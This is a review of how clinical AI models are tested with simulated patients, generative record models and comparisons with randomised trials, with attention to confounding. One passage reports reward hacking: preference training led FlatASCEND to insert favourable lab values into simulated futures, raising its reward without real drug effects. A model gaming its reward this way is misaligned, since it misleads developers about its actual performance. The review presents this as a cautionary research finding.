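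3S Testing can also estimate accuracy in a different population. The team trained seven prediction models on American cancer patients and estimated their accuracy in Britain. They took the distribution of features such as age and cancer stage from British data and used the generator to fill in the rest. The resulting estimates were off by 0.009 to 0.051, whereas accuracy on the American test set was off by 0.170 to 0.346. In other tests with artificial shifts, 3S Testing's estimates were usually more accurate than those from moving or resampling the real data. But for downward shifts in the American cancer data, moving the values of one feature gave an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 5.5 for 3S Testing.

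This approach assumes that only the chosen features change in frequency and that their relation to everything else stays the same. It can't replace an intervention. If a tester used such a generator to simulate a hospital where every patient is scanned with scanner A, 90% of the generated patients would be severely ill, because that was true of scanner A's patients in the training data. Actually switching every patient to scanner A would leave the share of severely ill patients at 50%.

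*FairSelect* (2026) controls the causes by building synthetic datasets modelled on a glaucoma prediction task and giving each a deliberate fault, such as a measurement that reads differently in one group. These datasets can show whether a fairness correction repairs the fault it is meant for, but not how accurate a model is for a real group of patients.

### An audit of inputs and thresholds

The model with an AUROC of 0.961 that failed two of Bellibatlu's five checks was trained on simulated patients. Bellibatlu generated 10,000 of them, computed a risk from inputs such as age, diabetes and earlier hospital stays, added noise, and labelled the top 30% as having the outcome. The high AUROC reflects this way of making the labels, as the paper acknowledges. Bellibatlu then repeated the checks on models trained on three real datasets: a heart disease study from 1989, readmissions at 130 American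 hospitals between 1999 and 2008, and a national health survey from 2024.

| | To pass | Simulated | Heart disease | Readmission | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in test set | | 2,000 | 61 | 19,899 | 1,950 |
| AUROC | | 0.961 | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.836 |
| Decisions changed by small input changes | under 5% | 6.4%, fail | 7.8%, unclear | 0.04%, pass | 1.1%, pass |
| Largest AUROC gap between subgroups | at most 0.05 | 0.059, unclear | 0.118, unclear | 0.262, fail | 0.328, fail |
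| Decisions changed by moving the threshold | at most 10% | 19.9%, fail | 34.4%, fail | 49.1%, fail | 22.5%, fail |

A model passes a check only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is outside it. Every model passed the fourth check, which measures speed. The fifth compares the predictions with patients' need for care, but it doesn't count towards the result because its outcome depended on how the audit measured need.

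The stability check is the more useful of the two that the simulated model failed. It adds random noise to the inputs at two levels and raises every recorded age by 5% or 6%, to imitate differences between record systems. On the same simulated data, logistic regression and a random forest passed with 2.7% and 1.9% of decisions changed, although their AUROCs were within 0.01 of the failing XGBoost model's. The check revealed a difference between the models that their AUROCs did not show. But the result depends on which changes are made to the inputs. Noise altered about 10% of XGBoost's decisions and the age changes only 2.5% to 3.4%, so it would have passed a test that used the age changes alone.

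The threshold check is harder to defend. It moves the decision threshold from 50% to as far as 10% or 90%. Lowering it to 10% changes the decision for every patient with a predicted risk between 10% and 50%. A well-calibrated model for an uncertain disease will put many patients in that range and fail, while an overconfident model that pushes every prediction towards 0% or 100% could pass. All four models failed. Moving the threshold by only 5 points is a fairer test of a hospital's minor adjustments, and it changed at most 2% of decisions for the simulated patients.

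The readmission model's near-perfect stability may not be strong evidence of robustness either. If almost nobody has a predicted risk near the 50% threshold, small changes will move few patients across it. Bellibatlu set the limits in advance but concedes that no study links the 5% limit to harm, and recommends that users recalibrate all the limits.

### A blood pressure drug in simulated records

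A simulation can also test whether a model has learned what a treatment does. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EHRFlow, a model that forecasts a patient's future records. One network compresses the patient's current record into a representation, and another summarises their history. A third learns how fast and in what direction the representation moves over time. To make a forecast, EHRFlow follows this movement to the requested date and converts the result back into diagnoses and measurements.

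The team first tested the model on five invented diseases whose rules determine when history should matter. In one, a drug causes permanent damage once a patient has taken it for 180 days in total, so two patients who look alike today can have different futures. Access to history raised the model's accuracy on this disease from 0.785 to 0.865, counting a forecast as correct if the recorded code was among the model's top five. In another disease, a patient's future depends only on their current state, and access to history raised accuracy much less, from 0.767 to 0.775. The difference between these gains is good evidence that the model uses history for the intended reason. The small gain in the second disease is plausible because past visits help to reveal a current state that the latest record shows only in part.

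The drug experiment used Synthea, an open-source simulator that uses rules to generate the course of patients' diseases and care. The team simulated the same population twice from identical random starting points, once with drugs for high blood pressure and once with those prescriptions suppressed. Among 19,618 patients, the drugs lowered the last systolic reading within five years by an average of 20.48 mmHg. EHRFlow was then used to estimate this effect, with both versions of each patient available in the paired design and only one in the split design.

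| EHRFlow version and design | Estimated effect (mmHg) | Error | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process paths, paired | −19.42 | 1.06 | 2.33 |
| Gaussian process paths, split | −18.41 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| Spline paths, paired | −18.83 | 1.65 | 2.27 |
| Spline paths, split | −20.41 | 0.07 | 1.72 |

The two versions differ in how they draw a smooth path between a patient's observations during training. The error of 0.07 mmHg is partly luck, because it is the average of ten runs that differed from each other by much more, and the standard error of that average is about 0.5 mmHg.

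Treatment assignment was not confounded. Synthea prescribes blood pressure drugs to every patient with high blood pressure, so the team had to create the untreated group by blocking prescriptions. In the split design, a scrambled version of each patient's identification number decided who was treated, which effectively made the assignment random. The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore enough to estimate the effect. That difference was −22.58 mmHg, and its error of 2.10, obtained without any forecasting model, was about the same as EHRFlow's worst result.

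Real records would bring back confounding by indication. Suppose treated patients have blood pressure readings of 140 and would have had 160 without the drug, while untreated patients have readings of 130. A model could predict both groups' readings perfectly and still estimate that the drug raises blood pressure. EHRFlow has a setting that controls how strongly treatment influences its forecasts, and the team chose the value whose forecasts best matched observed readings. With confounded records, this method could select a value that gives the wrong treatment effect.

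The experiment shows that EHRFlow can carry a treatment effect through its representation and back into a blood pressure reading. It is weak evidence that the model could find such an effect in hospital records, which is why Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call it a proof of concept. A harder simulation would make doctors' decisions depend on information the model doesn't have. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) includes one, in which a doctor's unrecorded judgement raises both the chance of treatment and the outcome score. The true average effect is 0.60, but simply comparing treated with untreated patients would give a figure several times too large, so a model that recovered 0.60 would have done more than compare the two groups. Testing a model by adding drugs to real patients' records is harder still, because no simulator supplies the true effect.

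### What an invented world can establish

The main objection to all these tests is that a simulated world contains only the mechanisms its author put there. If the author doesn't think of a hospital that stores some X-rays with black and white reversed, no simulated patient will have a reversed X-ray. Authors may also build worlds that suit their own methods. Panayiotou and colleagues cite evidence that even small changes to the rules can change how the compared methods rank.

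Making the data more realistic doesn't solve this. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) warns that synthetic records can score well on standard measures and still lack what reliable inference needs. As an extreme case, suppose we replace the scanner in the example with a toxin to which half the patients were exposed by chance, and severity matches exposure 90% of the time because the toxin causes the illness. The records would be statistically identical to the training hospital's. But assigning the toxin at random would leave its AUROC at 0.90, whereas assigning scanners at random reduces theirs to 0.50. A tester can identify the right simulation only by knowing how hospitals use scanners and how toxins work.

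Panayiotou and colleagues reduce the simulation designer's influence by generating many causal models at random. The user specifies a class of models, for example by the number of variables, the share that stays hidden and the shape of the equations. The program then draws models from that class, computes the true effects and shows how a method performs across them. If the equations are flexible enough, every model in the class has some chance of being drawn, though some may be very rare. Random drawing makes it harder to pick an example that favours a particular method, but the user still chooses the class.

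Real data rarely allow anyone to change one thing at a time, which is the best reply to the objection. The developers of the postoperative thirst model, for example, couldn't identify why it lost its calibration. In a simulation, if only the scanner rule changes and AUROC falls, the fall must come from that change. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) similarly argues that simulation lets researchers choose the truth in advance and expose failures before deployment. Panayiotou and colleagues go further and argue that only synthetic data give reliable access to the true answers to causal questions, though they accept that synthetic data can't replace real data.

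This reply is convincing when a model fails the test, but much weaker when it passes. If a model fails when only the scanner changes, developers know that this change is enough to make it fail and what to look for in a hospital. If it passes, the result applies only to scanner changes. Neither result shows how often hospitals change their scanners, so neither gives the expected loss of accuracy at a real hospital.

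Segal and colleagues trained new models on simulated patients, so their results concern types of model, not any product a hospital might buy. To test a finished product, researchers have to run it on simulated records, and it may fail because those records look unlike its training data. They can check for this by first running it on patients simulated under the original rules. If it already does badly on those patients, a further drop in performance after the intervention is hard to interpret.

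## FlatASCEND and TWICE: adding drugs to simulated patient records

Researchers who simulated a blood pressure drug in Synthea knew its true effect from the simulator's rules. Hospital records don't include a drug's true effect, but in 2026 two teams tried to estimate drug effects from them, using models called FlatASCEND and TWICE.

FlatASCEND and TWICE are generative event models, which represent a patient's record as a sequence of tokens that stand for events such as a laboratory result or a drug order. Each model learns to predict each token from those before it. To simulate a patient's future, it draws the next token at random from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats.

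### From a record to a treatment effect

To estimate what a drug does, researchers cut off a real patient record at the moment of a treatment decision and make two copies. They add an order for the drug to one copy only, simulate many futures from each and count how often an outcome occurs. If glucose falls too low in 4 of 50 futures with insulin and in 2 of 50 without it, the estimated effect for that patient is an increase of 4 percentage points. The average over many patients is the estimated effect for the group.

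Statisticians call this Monte Carlo g-computation. G-computation, which James Robins introduced in 1986, predicts outcomes from patients' histories under each treatment and averages them. "Monte Carlo" means that random samples stand in for the full range of possible futures. The result is a causal effect only if

P(outcome | do(drug), record) = P(outcome | drug, record)

As with the pneumonia records, this requires the record to contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. Among patients with similar records, some must also have received the drug and others not, a condition called positivity.

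An invented example shows what happens when records omit the reason for a treatment. Suppose 100 patients have the same high potassium reading. In 20 of them the reading is false, because blood cells burst in the test tube and released potassium. A repeat test is normal for these 20 and for 20 of the others. Doctors recognise some of the false readings and give 10 of those patients potassium chloride, which raises potassium. All 10 have a normal repeat test, compared with 30 of the 90 patients who didn't get the drug. If the records don't mention the doctors' suspicion, a model trained on them will predict that potassium chloride makes a normal result three times as likely.

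### Ten drug comparisons with FlatASCEND

In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained a model with 14.5 million parameters on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, after sorting each type of laboratory result into five bands from lowest to highest. For each of ten comparisons, they took 500 patients (443 in one comparison) who had received a drug and cut each record just before the drug first appeared. They sampled 200 futures with the drug and 200 with a comparator, blocking other drugs of the same class.

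| Drug and outcome | Simulated change | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 bands | Correct |
| Steroid, glucose | +0.119 bands | Correct |
| Furosemide instead of spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 bands | Correct |
| Diuretics, potassium | −0.040 bands | Correct |
| Vasopressors, death | +6.9 points | Correct |
| Statin in sepsis, death | −0.4 points | Correct |
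| Insulin, glucose | +0.104 bands | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class, clotting time | −0.011 bands | Wrong |
| Steroid in sepsis, death | +1.4 points | Wrong |
| Statin, glucose (expected effect zero) | +0.012 bands | Wrong |

The team scored six results as correct but counts only the first four as direct drug effects. Doctors give vasopressors, which raise dangerously low blood pressure, to very sick patients, and the team scored the simulated rise in deaths as correct because it reflects this. The apparent rise in glucose with insulin also reflects prescribing, since doctors give insulin to people with high glucose, but the team scored it as wrong. Both results are wrong if the test is what the drugs do, and both are correct if the test is whether the model reproduces patterns in the records.

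The scores for statins are also inconsistent. A trial had found that statins don't reduce deaths in sepsis, so the expected effect was zero in both statin comparisons. Both simulated effects were small, but their 95% intervals excluded zero. The team accepted one as close enough and counted the other as a failed negative control. When all ten results are judged by the same standard, four are clearly correct.

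Six of the comparisons concern a drug's direct effect on a laboratory value. The model got four of those six directions right, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because random guessing would get at least four right about a third of the time. Nine of the ten results were statistically significant, but this shows only that the model's predictions consistently moved in one direction, which may be the wrong one.

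Prescribing habits alone could produce the correct direction of effect for warfarin. Each record covers a single admission, so someone who has taken warfarin for years looks like a new user when the hospital first orders it, even though their clotting time may already be long. The comparison of furosemide with spironolactone is more convincing. Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, so doctors tend to avoid it when potassium is high. Habits alone should therefore associate furosemide with higher potassium, but the model predicted lower potassium, which is the true effect.

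### Many futures from few patients

A simulator can produce unlimited futures, which makes it easy to overstate certainty. Two hundred futures for one patient say nothing about how other patients would respond. Suppose the drug's effect varies between patients with variance B, and random sampling adds variance W to each pair of futures. With n patients and m pairs each, the variance of the average effect is

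(B + W/m) / n

More futures reduce only the part that comes from W. Pooling all the futures as if each came from a different patient wrongly divides B by m as well.

Sainsbury and colleagues use warfarin to demonstrate the problem. The p-value was below 0.0001 when they pooled 200 futures from each of 200 patients, but 0.717 when they used one number per patient. They needed 1,500 patients to bring the latter down to 0.0002. The ten comparisons therefore use one number per patient.

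The team also subtracts each patient's earlier laboratory values from the results in both arms, to control for differences before treatment. But both arms start from the same record, so the subtraction cancels out and leaves any confounding in place.

Realistic-looking records don't solve the problem either. A trivial model that picks each event from the previous one alone, ignoring the rest of the patient's history, matched or beat FlatASCEND on four measures of how closely simulated MIMIC-IV records resemble real ones.

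The team tested whether FlatASCEND uses a patient's history by shuffling the events in each record before adding the drug. This halved the effect of steroids on glucose, from +0.155 to +0.077 bands. The effect of diuretics on potassium fell from −0.048 to −0.022, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The false rise in glucose after insulin barely changed, from +0.047 to +0.054. The team takes this as supporting evidence that the model uses a patient's history for real drug effects but not for confounded ones.

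That interpretation rests on a single confounded comparison. Doctors' reasons for prescribing also depend on the patient's history, so shuffling could weaken a confounded association too. The test shows that the order of events affects the model's predictions, but it can't separate a drug's effect from a doctor's reason for prescribing it.

### Reward training and a move to other hospitals

Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to improve the drug responses with direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce outputs with a high reward. They used a version of the model trained on a diabetes registry with about 61,000 patients. Its drug responses had the right direction in all three comparisons with sulphonylureas, an older class of diabetes drug, before this training and in none after it. For GLP-1 receptor agonists, a newer class, the odds ratio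 rose from 0.98 to 2.03.

The reward and the evaluation both depended on laboratory values in the simulated records. The model had learned to insert low values directly into treated patients' futures, without a plausible course of illness leading to them. The team suggests training on laboratory values but testing on outcomes such as heart attacks and deaths. The original associations were weak, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means no difference. Even so, the result is a useful warning, because a developer who looked only at the reward could have mistaken this for progress.

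FlatASCEND also transferred badly to eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 6.3 on MIMIC-IV to 776 on eICU. The model chooses among 220 tokens, so guessing evenly would score 220. One cause was that diagnoses made up 18.1% of the tokens in eICU but only 1.5% in MIMIC-IV. About 30 minutes of further training on eICU data reduced perplexity to 27.4. The team didn't repeat the drug comparisons on eICU, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that the model's drug responses are right at those hospitals.

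### TWICE as a forecaster

In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 79 million parameters, on intensive care records from Mass General Brigham. The training data covered 127,332 patients and 1.57 billion tokens. For each test patient, they sampled 50 futures starting 24 hours after admission to intensive care, and used them to predict 19 outcomes, such as low blood pressure, kidney injury and death.

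TWICE had a mean AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 supervised configurations, which the team trained separately on each outcome. The difference could easily be due to chance, but TWICE was not trained on any of the outcome labels. It was better at predicting who would need a ventilator (0.861 against 0.826) and worse at predicting death in intensive care (0.900 against 0.924). Its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an average error of 0.030 compared with 0.012.

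The team then ran both models, without retraining them, on about 5,000 intensive care stays from each of two public databases and scored the 17 outcomes available at all three sites.

| Mean AUROC, 17 outcomes | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWICE | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Best supervised model | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |

Both models lost much of their discrimination in eICU. TWICE's lead there may partly reflect missing data, because the supervised model averaged only 55 non-missing inputs per patient, compared with 154 at Mass General Brigham. The team left out 75 of the 208 eICU hospitals because they recorded too few heart rates or named drug orders. TWICE's average calibration error rose from 0.032 to 0.090 in eICU, so an eICU hospital would have to recalibrate it before using its probabilities.

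### Side effects and inert drugs

Lyu and colleagues tested TWICE's drug responses in seven scenarios. They chose the outcomes, expected directions and pass rule beforehand. An effect passes if its 95% interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero.

One scenario starts when a patient's potassium reaches 6.0 mmol/L, which happened in 221 stays. The team adds a drug order 63 minutes later, the typical delay in the training data. In the control arm, the team blocks all the drugs under test. The arms use the same random numbers until the order, so they are identical up to that point.

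Side effects are a good test of drug knowledge. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so the order reveals less about the value that the side effect changes. All four side effects the team had specified passed.

| Added drug | Predicted event | Change in probability (95% interval) | Other active drugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Low glucose within 6 hours | +3.1 points (2.3 to 3.9) | At most 0.6 points |
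| Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Slow heartbeat within 6 hours | +3.3 points (2.9 to 3.6) | About half as much |
| Propofol, a sedative | Low blood pressure within 2 hours | +2.2 points (1.7 to 2.7) | About as much |
| Dexamethasone, a steroid | High glucose within 24 hours | +10.9 points (7.6 to 15.0) | None |

The insulin result is the most persuasive. Doctors treating high potassium have good reason to avoid insulin in patients whose glucose is already low, so prescribing habits alone would produce the opposite result. The propofol result is weaker because two other sedatives had the same effect. The model may have learned what sedatives do, or that blood pressure often falls once doctors put a patient on a ventilator. Three of FlatASCEND's four direct effects were also side effects: a steroid raised glucose, and diuretics lowered potassium in two comparisons.

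As a negative control, the team added pantoprazole, a drug that prevents stomach ulcers, in every scenario. It shouldn't change potassium, glucose, blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate within hours. Pantoprazole had no detectable effect on the primary outcome after high potassium, low glucose or low blood pressure. Three other effects had intervals that excluded zero, so they count as shifts under the team's rule, but none exceeded 0.6 points. TWICE therefore doesn't treat every drug order as a strong sign of illness.

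But doctors give pantoprazole to prevent ulcers, not because potassium has just risen, so it tests confounding by indication less well than an inert drug ordered in response to the abnormal value. Intravenous calcium is such a drug when potassium is high, because it protects the heart without lowering potassium. Its estimated effect on the chance that the next potassium reading within four hours would be below 5.5 was +0.7 percentage points (interval −0.1 to 1.6). That interval includes no effect, but also nearly the whole 1.8-point effect of insulin on the same outcome.

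### When the opposite treatment also helps

The hardest tests concern the value a treatment is meant to correct. In four scenarios, Lyu and colleagues compared the guideline-recommended treatment with one that should worsen the problem.

| Problem | Recommended treatment | Opposite treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin: improved, +1.8 points (0.9 to 2.8) | Potassium chloride: improved, +1.3 points (0.6 to 2.2) |
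| Low glucose | Dextrose: improved | Insulin: improved about as much |
| Low oxygen on a ventilator | More oxygen: improved | Less oxygen: improved about as much |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine: worsened, −1.4 points (−1.7 to −1.0) | Nicardipine: did not worsen |

The opposite treatment failed the test in all four scenarios. The effects were smaller on the primary potassium outcome, a reading below 6.0 within two hours. They were +1.1 points for insulin and +0.7 for potassium chloride, and the interval for potassium chloride included zero. A model can therefore match the best supervised forecaster and still predict that potassium chloride lowers potassium.

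The problem is clearest with insulin. In TWICE's simulated futures, adding insulin makes low glucose more likely when a patient has high potassium, but makes normal glucose more likely when a patient has low glucose. The drug therefore appears to lower glucose in the first case and raise it in the second. The model seems to have learned what usually follows an insulin order in each situation, which only sometimes matches what insulin does.

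Some of this could be a measurement artefact. The comparison includes a simulated glucose value only if the model also simulates a glucose test, and it simulated one within the hour in 41% of futures after insulin and 35% without treatment. Adding insulin may therefore have changed which patients were included. Such an artefact can't explain the oxygen result, since 98% of futures in every arm contained an oxygen reading.

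Another possible explanation is that the arms allowed different later treatment. In the control arm, the team blocked all the drugs under test throughout the simulated future, but in the other arms the model could simulate further treatment after the added order. A patient who received potassium chloride could therefore get insulin later, while a control patient could not. The pantoprazole arm allowed the same later treatment and showed little effect, so this difference can't be the general explanation. It could still matter for insulin at low glucose if an insulin order makes the model more likely to simulate dextrose soon afterwards.

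Confounding by indication is still the most likely main cause. Patients whose low blood pressure is about to recover don't need norepinephrine, so those who are given it tend to be the ones whose pressure will stay low, much as the asthma patients who received intensive care tended to be the ones who survived. A standard statistical model using the same scenarios made a larger error than TWICE, estimating that norepinephrine lowers the chance of adequate blood pressure within an hour by 14.7 percentage points. It also got insulin's effect on potassium backwards, which TWICE did not. This suggests that the error comes more from the records than from TWICE's design, though TWICE's error may be smaller partly because its predictions change little in response to any order.

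The team also looked at patients who had received one of the treatments. If the model had learned the treatments' effects, adding the treatment a patient received should improve its forecast. Across 26 combinations of treatment and outcome, no improvement was distinguishable from chance. In the scenarios with an opposite treatment, adding the treatment the patient received never gave a better forecast than adding its opposite.

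### Agreement with a trial can mean no response

The remaining two scenarios imitate randomised trials. The ROSE trial found that giving a muscle relaxant early to patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, did not change deaths at 90 days. In 36 similar patients, TWICE predicted a change in hospital deaths of +1.3 points (interval −2.6 to 5.1), which agrees with the trial.

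RECOVERY found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81). In 32 similar patients, TWICE gave a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04). The intervals don't overlap, and the model missed most of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because TWICE had no COVID-19 test results and the team counted deaths in hospital rather than within 28 days.

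The agreement with ROSE is weak evidence that the model predicts drug effects correctly, because a model that ignored drug orders would also match a trial that found no effect. No drug added in either trial scenario, including pantoprazole, changed predicted deaths by more than 2.5 points.

The result depended on how long the simulations ran. When the team stopped each simulated future after 4,096 tokens, the muscle relaxant appeared to raise deaths by 14.3 points. Patients who die early need fewer tokens than patients with long stays, so early deaths were overrepresented among the futures that had reached an outcome. The excess disappeared when the team allowed 32,768 tokens.

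### The Causal Hallucination Score

A single score for such failures would make models easier to compare. *Auditing Black-Box Trends*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, proposes one called the Causal Hallucination Score, which measures how much a model's estimated treatment effects differ from a reference model's.

The paper tests two general forecasting models, Lag-Llama and Chronos-T5. Both associate vasopressors with higher mortality, which the paper calls a severe safety failure. Sainsbury and colleagues had scored the same association as correct for FlatASCEND. The paper's stricter judgement is right if anyone plans to use a model to choose treatments.

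The score's weakness is its reference, a neural network called GRU-D that adjusts for how likely each patient was to receive treatment. Its estimated effect, +0.005, is in the expected direction but small, and it comes from observational records. If those records omit doctors' reasons for treating patients, the reference can be wrong, and a model with a better estimate would then receive a worse score.

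The paper checks the reference with a second statistical method and a placebo test. Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence if both assume that the records contain the reasons for treatment. A placebo test can reveal that a method finds effects where none exist, but it can't confirm the size of a real effect. In the TWICE study, a standard method made a large error on norepinephrine, which shows why a reference needs its own opposite-treatment test.

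### Would a fuller record help?

Lyu and colleagues suggest adding doctors' notes and images to the record because they contain some of the reasons for treatment. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) gives reason for caution. It tested four general forecasting models on simulated series in which a third factor influenced both the outcome and a control variable, such as a dose. The true effect of the control variable was always 1.

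Bai used each model to estimate the effect twice, once after a history with this confounding and once after a history in which the control variable varied independently of the third factor. A model that had identified the true effect would produce the same estimate both times. With the third factor hidden, the estimates were higher after the confounded history by an average of 0.57 to 0.95. When Bai supplied the factor, including its future values, ordinary regression closed the gap, but the four models still had average gaps of 0.40 to 0.78. The record therefore needs to include the reasons for treatment, but a model may still fail to use them. One model had no gap when Bai switched off its handling of control variables, because it then ignored them. TWICE's agreement with ROSE has the same problem.

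Further training on 3,000 artificial series with known interventions reduced the gap by 52% to 61% in the best version, while forecasting errors rose by only 1% to 3%. This training used correct answers from a simulator, which FlatASCEND's reward did not. Bai didn't test the method on clinical records.

How researchers add a treatment also affects the response. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 945,707 hours of intensive care and found that some entries never appear alone. Twenty dialysis settings, for example, occur only in hours when the patient is on dialysis. Adding one of these settings to the record of a patient who is not on dialysis creates a combination that never occurs in the data, so positivity fails.

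They then edited 1,019 records at the start of mechanical ventilation. Copying a full set of ventilator settings from a similar patient changed another model's prediction 33% to 80% more than copying a single setting. TWICE's responses may therefore be small partly because each edit added only one order or changed only one setting. Wang and colleagues caution that a larger response isn't necessarily a correct one, and a fuller edit wouldn't explain why potassium chloride appears to lower potassium.

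### Separating drug knowledge from prescribing habits

The value of a control depends on which bad models could pass it. Examples of bad models include one that ignores drug orders and one that has learned only when doctors prescribe each drug.

| Control | Model that ignores orders | Model that knows only habits | TWICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial that found no effect | Passes | Could pass | Passed |
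| Inert drug ordered for other reasons | Passes | Could pass | Three small shifts |
| Inert drug ordered for the abnormal value | Passes | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Side effect that doctors try to avoid | Fails | Fails | Passed for insulin |
| Recommended treatment improves its target | Fails | Could pass | Three of four |
| Opposite treatment worsens the target | Fails | Usually fails | None of four |

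Only tests of side effects and opposite treatments can expose both kinds of bad model. Predicting a side effect specific to one drug is good evidence that the model has learned something about that drug, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the drug's intended effect, which is usually what a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know. The opposite-treatment test checks this directly, but it has to include the recommended treatment as well, because a model that predicts harm after every order would pass a test that used only the opposite treatment.

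The gap between the two treatments' effects is also more informative than either effect alone. At high potassium, insulin's advantage over potassium chloride in TWICE was only about half a percentage point. Even a much larger gap would not establish the size of either drug's effect, because doctors order the drugs for different reasons and the resulting biases may not cancel out.

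## Checking simulated treatment effects against clinical trials

TWICE imitated only two trials, one of which found no effect. A harder test is to compare a model with many trials of treatments that work to different degrees. Two papers from 2026 attempt this. One compares a model of human physiology with 41 published results. The other collects nearly 10,000 comparisons from registered trials and measures how much a model's accuracy depends on knowing which drug a trial tested.

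Randomised trials are the best available check on simulated treatment effects because they assign treatment at random. The groups are therefore alike on average, even in unrecorded ways, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect.

A simulation also has to use patients similar to those in the trial, and the same drug, dose, comparator, outcome and length of follow-up. Trials usually count everyone assigned to a drug, including people who stop taking it, so a simulation in which everyone takes every dose estimates a different effect. A model can match a trial's cholesterol results and still underestimate a statin's effect on heart attacks, because statins prevent more disease in trials than their effect on cholesterol would predict (*Modelling multiple disease risk factors for microsimulation studies*, 2026).

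For some simulators, agreement with trials is little evidence of accuracy. The same review describes models of public health programmes that take a drug's effect from trials and apply it to each simulated patient, so they match those trials by construction. The physiology model learned from people's measurements instead, so its results could have disagreed with the trials.

### Forty-one comparisons with HealthFormer

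*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) trained this model, HealthFormer, on data from more than 15,000 volunteers in the Human Phenotype Project. The data cover 667 kinds of measurement, including blood tests, body composition, sleep and diet, and some volunteers returned for further visits about two years apart. Only 4,390 volunteers had any medication on record. Like FlatASCEND and TWICE, HealthFormer learned to predict the next token in a record, but it can also predict a later measurement without simulating each event before it. A user names a measurement and a date, and the model returns a probability for each possible value.

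The team built synthetic participants from each trial's published baseline table, which gives the mean and spread of characteristics such as age, weight and blood pressure. For each comparison, they drew 200 people, sampling each characteristic from a bell curve with that mean and spread and cutting off implausible values. Each comparison used one of four templates, for trials of blood lipids, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or obesity. The team then added tokens for the drug or exercise to a copy of each record, with more tokens for more frequent or longer treatment. The estimated effect is the percentage difference between the average predictions with and without treatment. For example, if average LDL cholesterol is 160 without the drug and 120 with it, the effect is a 25% reduction.

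The published results came from trials and from meta-analyses, which pool several trials. HealthFormer predicted the right direction of effect in all 41 comparisons, and 30 of its estimates were within the published 95% interval. The table shows three of those 30 and six of the 11 that were outside the interval.

| Treatment and measurement | HealthFormer | Published change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
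| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% (17.5 to 19.7) |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% (6.5 to 8.5) |
| Chlorthalidone, systolic blood pressure | 7.7% | 8.2% (7.2 to 9.2) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% (43 to 49) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% (35.5 to 38.5) |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% (13.8 to 16.0) |
| Losartan, systolic blood pressure | 15.0% | 17.4% (16.7 to 17.9) |
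| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5 to 3.3) |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% (2.0 to 4.5) |

HealthFormer underestimated the largest effects. Lutsker and colleagues suggest that few volunteers in a general population experience changes that large, that the data contain little about semaglutide, and that the drug tokens don't distinguish moderate from intensive statin treatment. The last explanation fits poorly, because 46% and 37% are the trial's results for 10 mg, the lowest dose tested of each statin. The model overestimated how much some diabetes drugs lower blood pressure and weight, possibly because its estimates included other improvements that happened at the same time.

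The simulated effects had the correct direction in all 41 comparisons, but the treatment improved the measurement in every one, so a rule that always predicts improvement would score just as well. The methods section also lists two harmful effects, a rise in HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) with statins and a fall in HDL ("good") cholesterol with beta-blockers, but the results include neither.

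HealthFormer doesn't follow that rule, though. In separate simulations, rosuvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol but left haemoglobin, a thyroid hormone and two sleep measures unchanged. Allopurinol, a gout drug, lowered uric acid but not haemoglobin, while iron raised haemoglobin and left uric acid unchanged. This is good evidence that the model associates particular drugs with particular measurements. One control is doubtful, because the team counts unchanged HbA1c on statins as correct even though their own methods list a rise as a known effect.

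The count of 30 estimates inside the interval also depends on how precise each trial was. For empagliflozin combined with losartan, HealthFormer predicted a 15.0% fall in blood pressure, and the published figure was 10.8%. The prediction counts as a match because the interval runs from 7.2% to 15.1%. The prediction for losartan alone was closer to its published figure but counts as a miss because its interval is narrow.

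### Changes from baseline and effects of drugs

HealthFormer's estimates are differences from an untreated copy of the same participants, whereas the published figures are changes from baseline. The losartan trial, LIFE, compared the drug with another blood pressure drug, atenolol, and had no untreated group. Its figure of 17.4% is the fall in blood pressure among people taking losartan. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, for example because people join such trials when their readings are unusually high. Losartan's actual effect could therefore be smaller than 17.4%, in which case a model that matched the published figure would be overestimating it.

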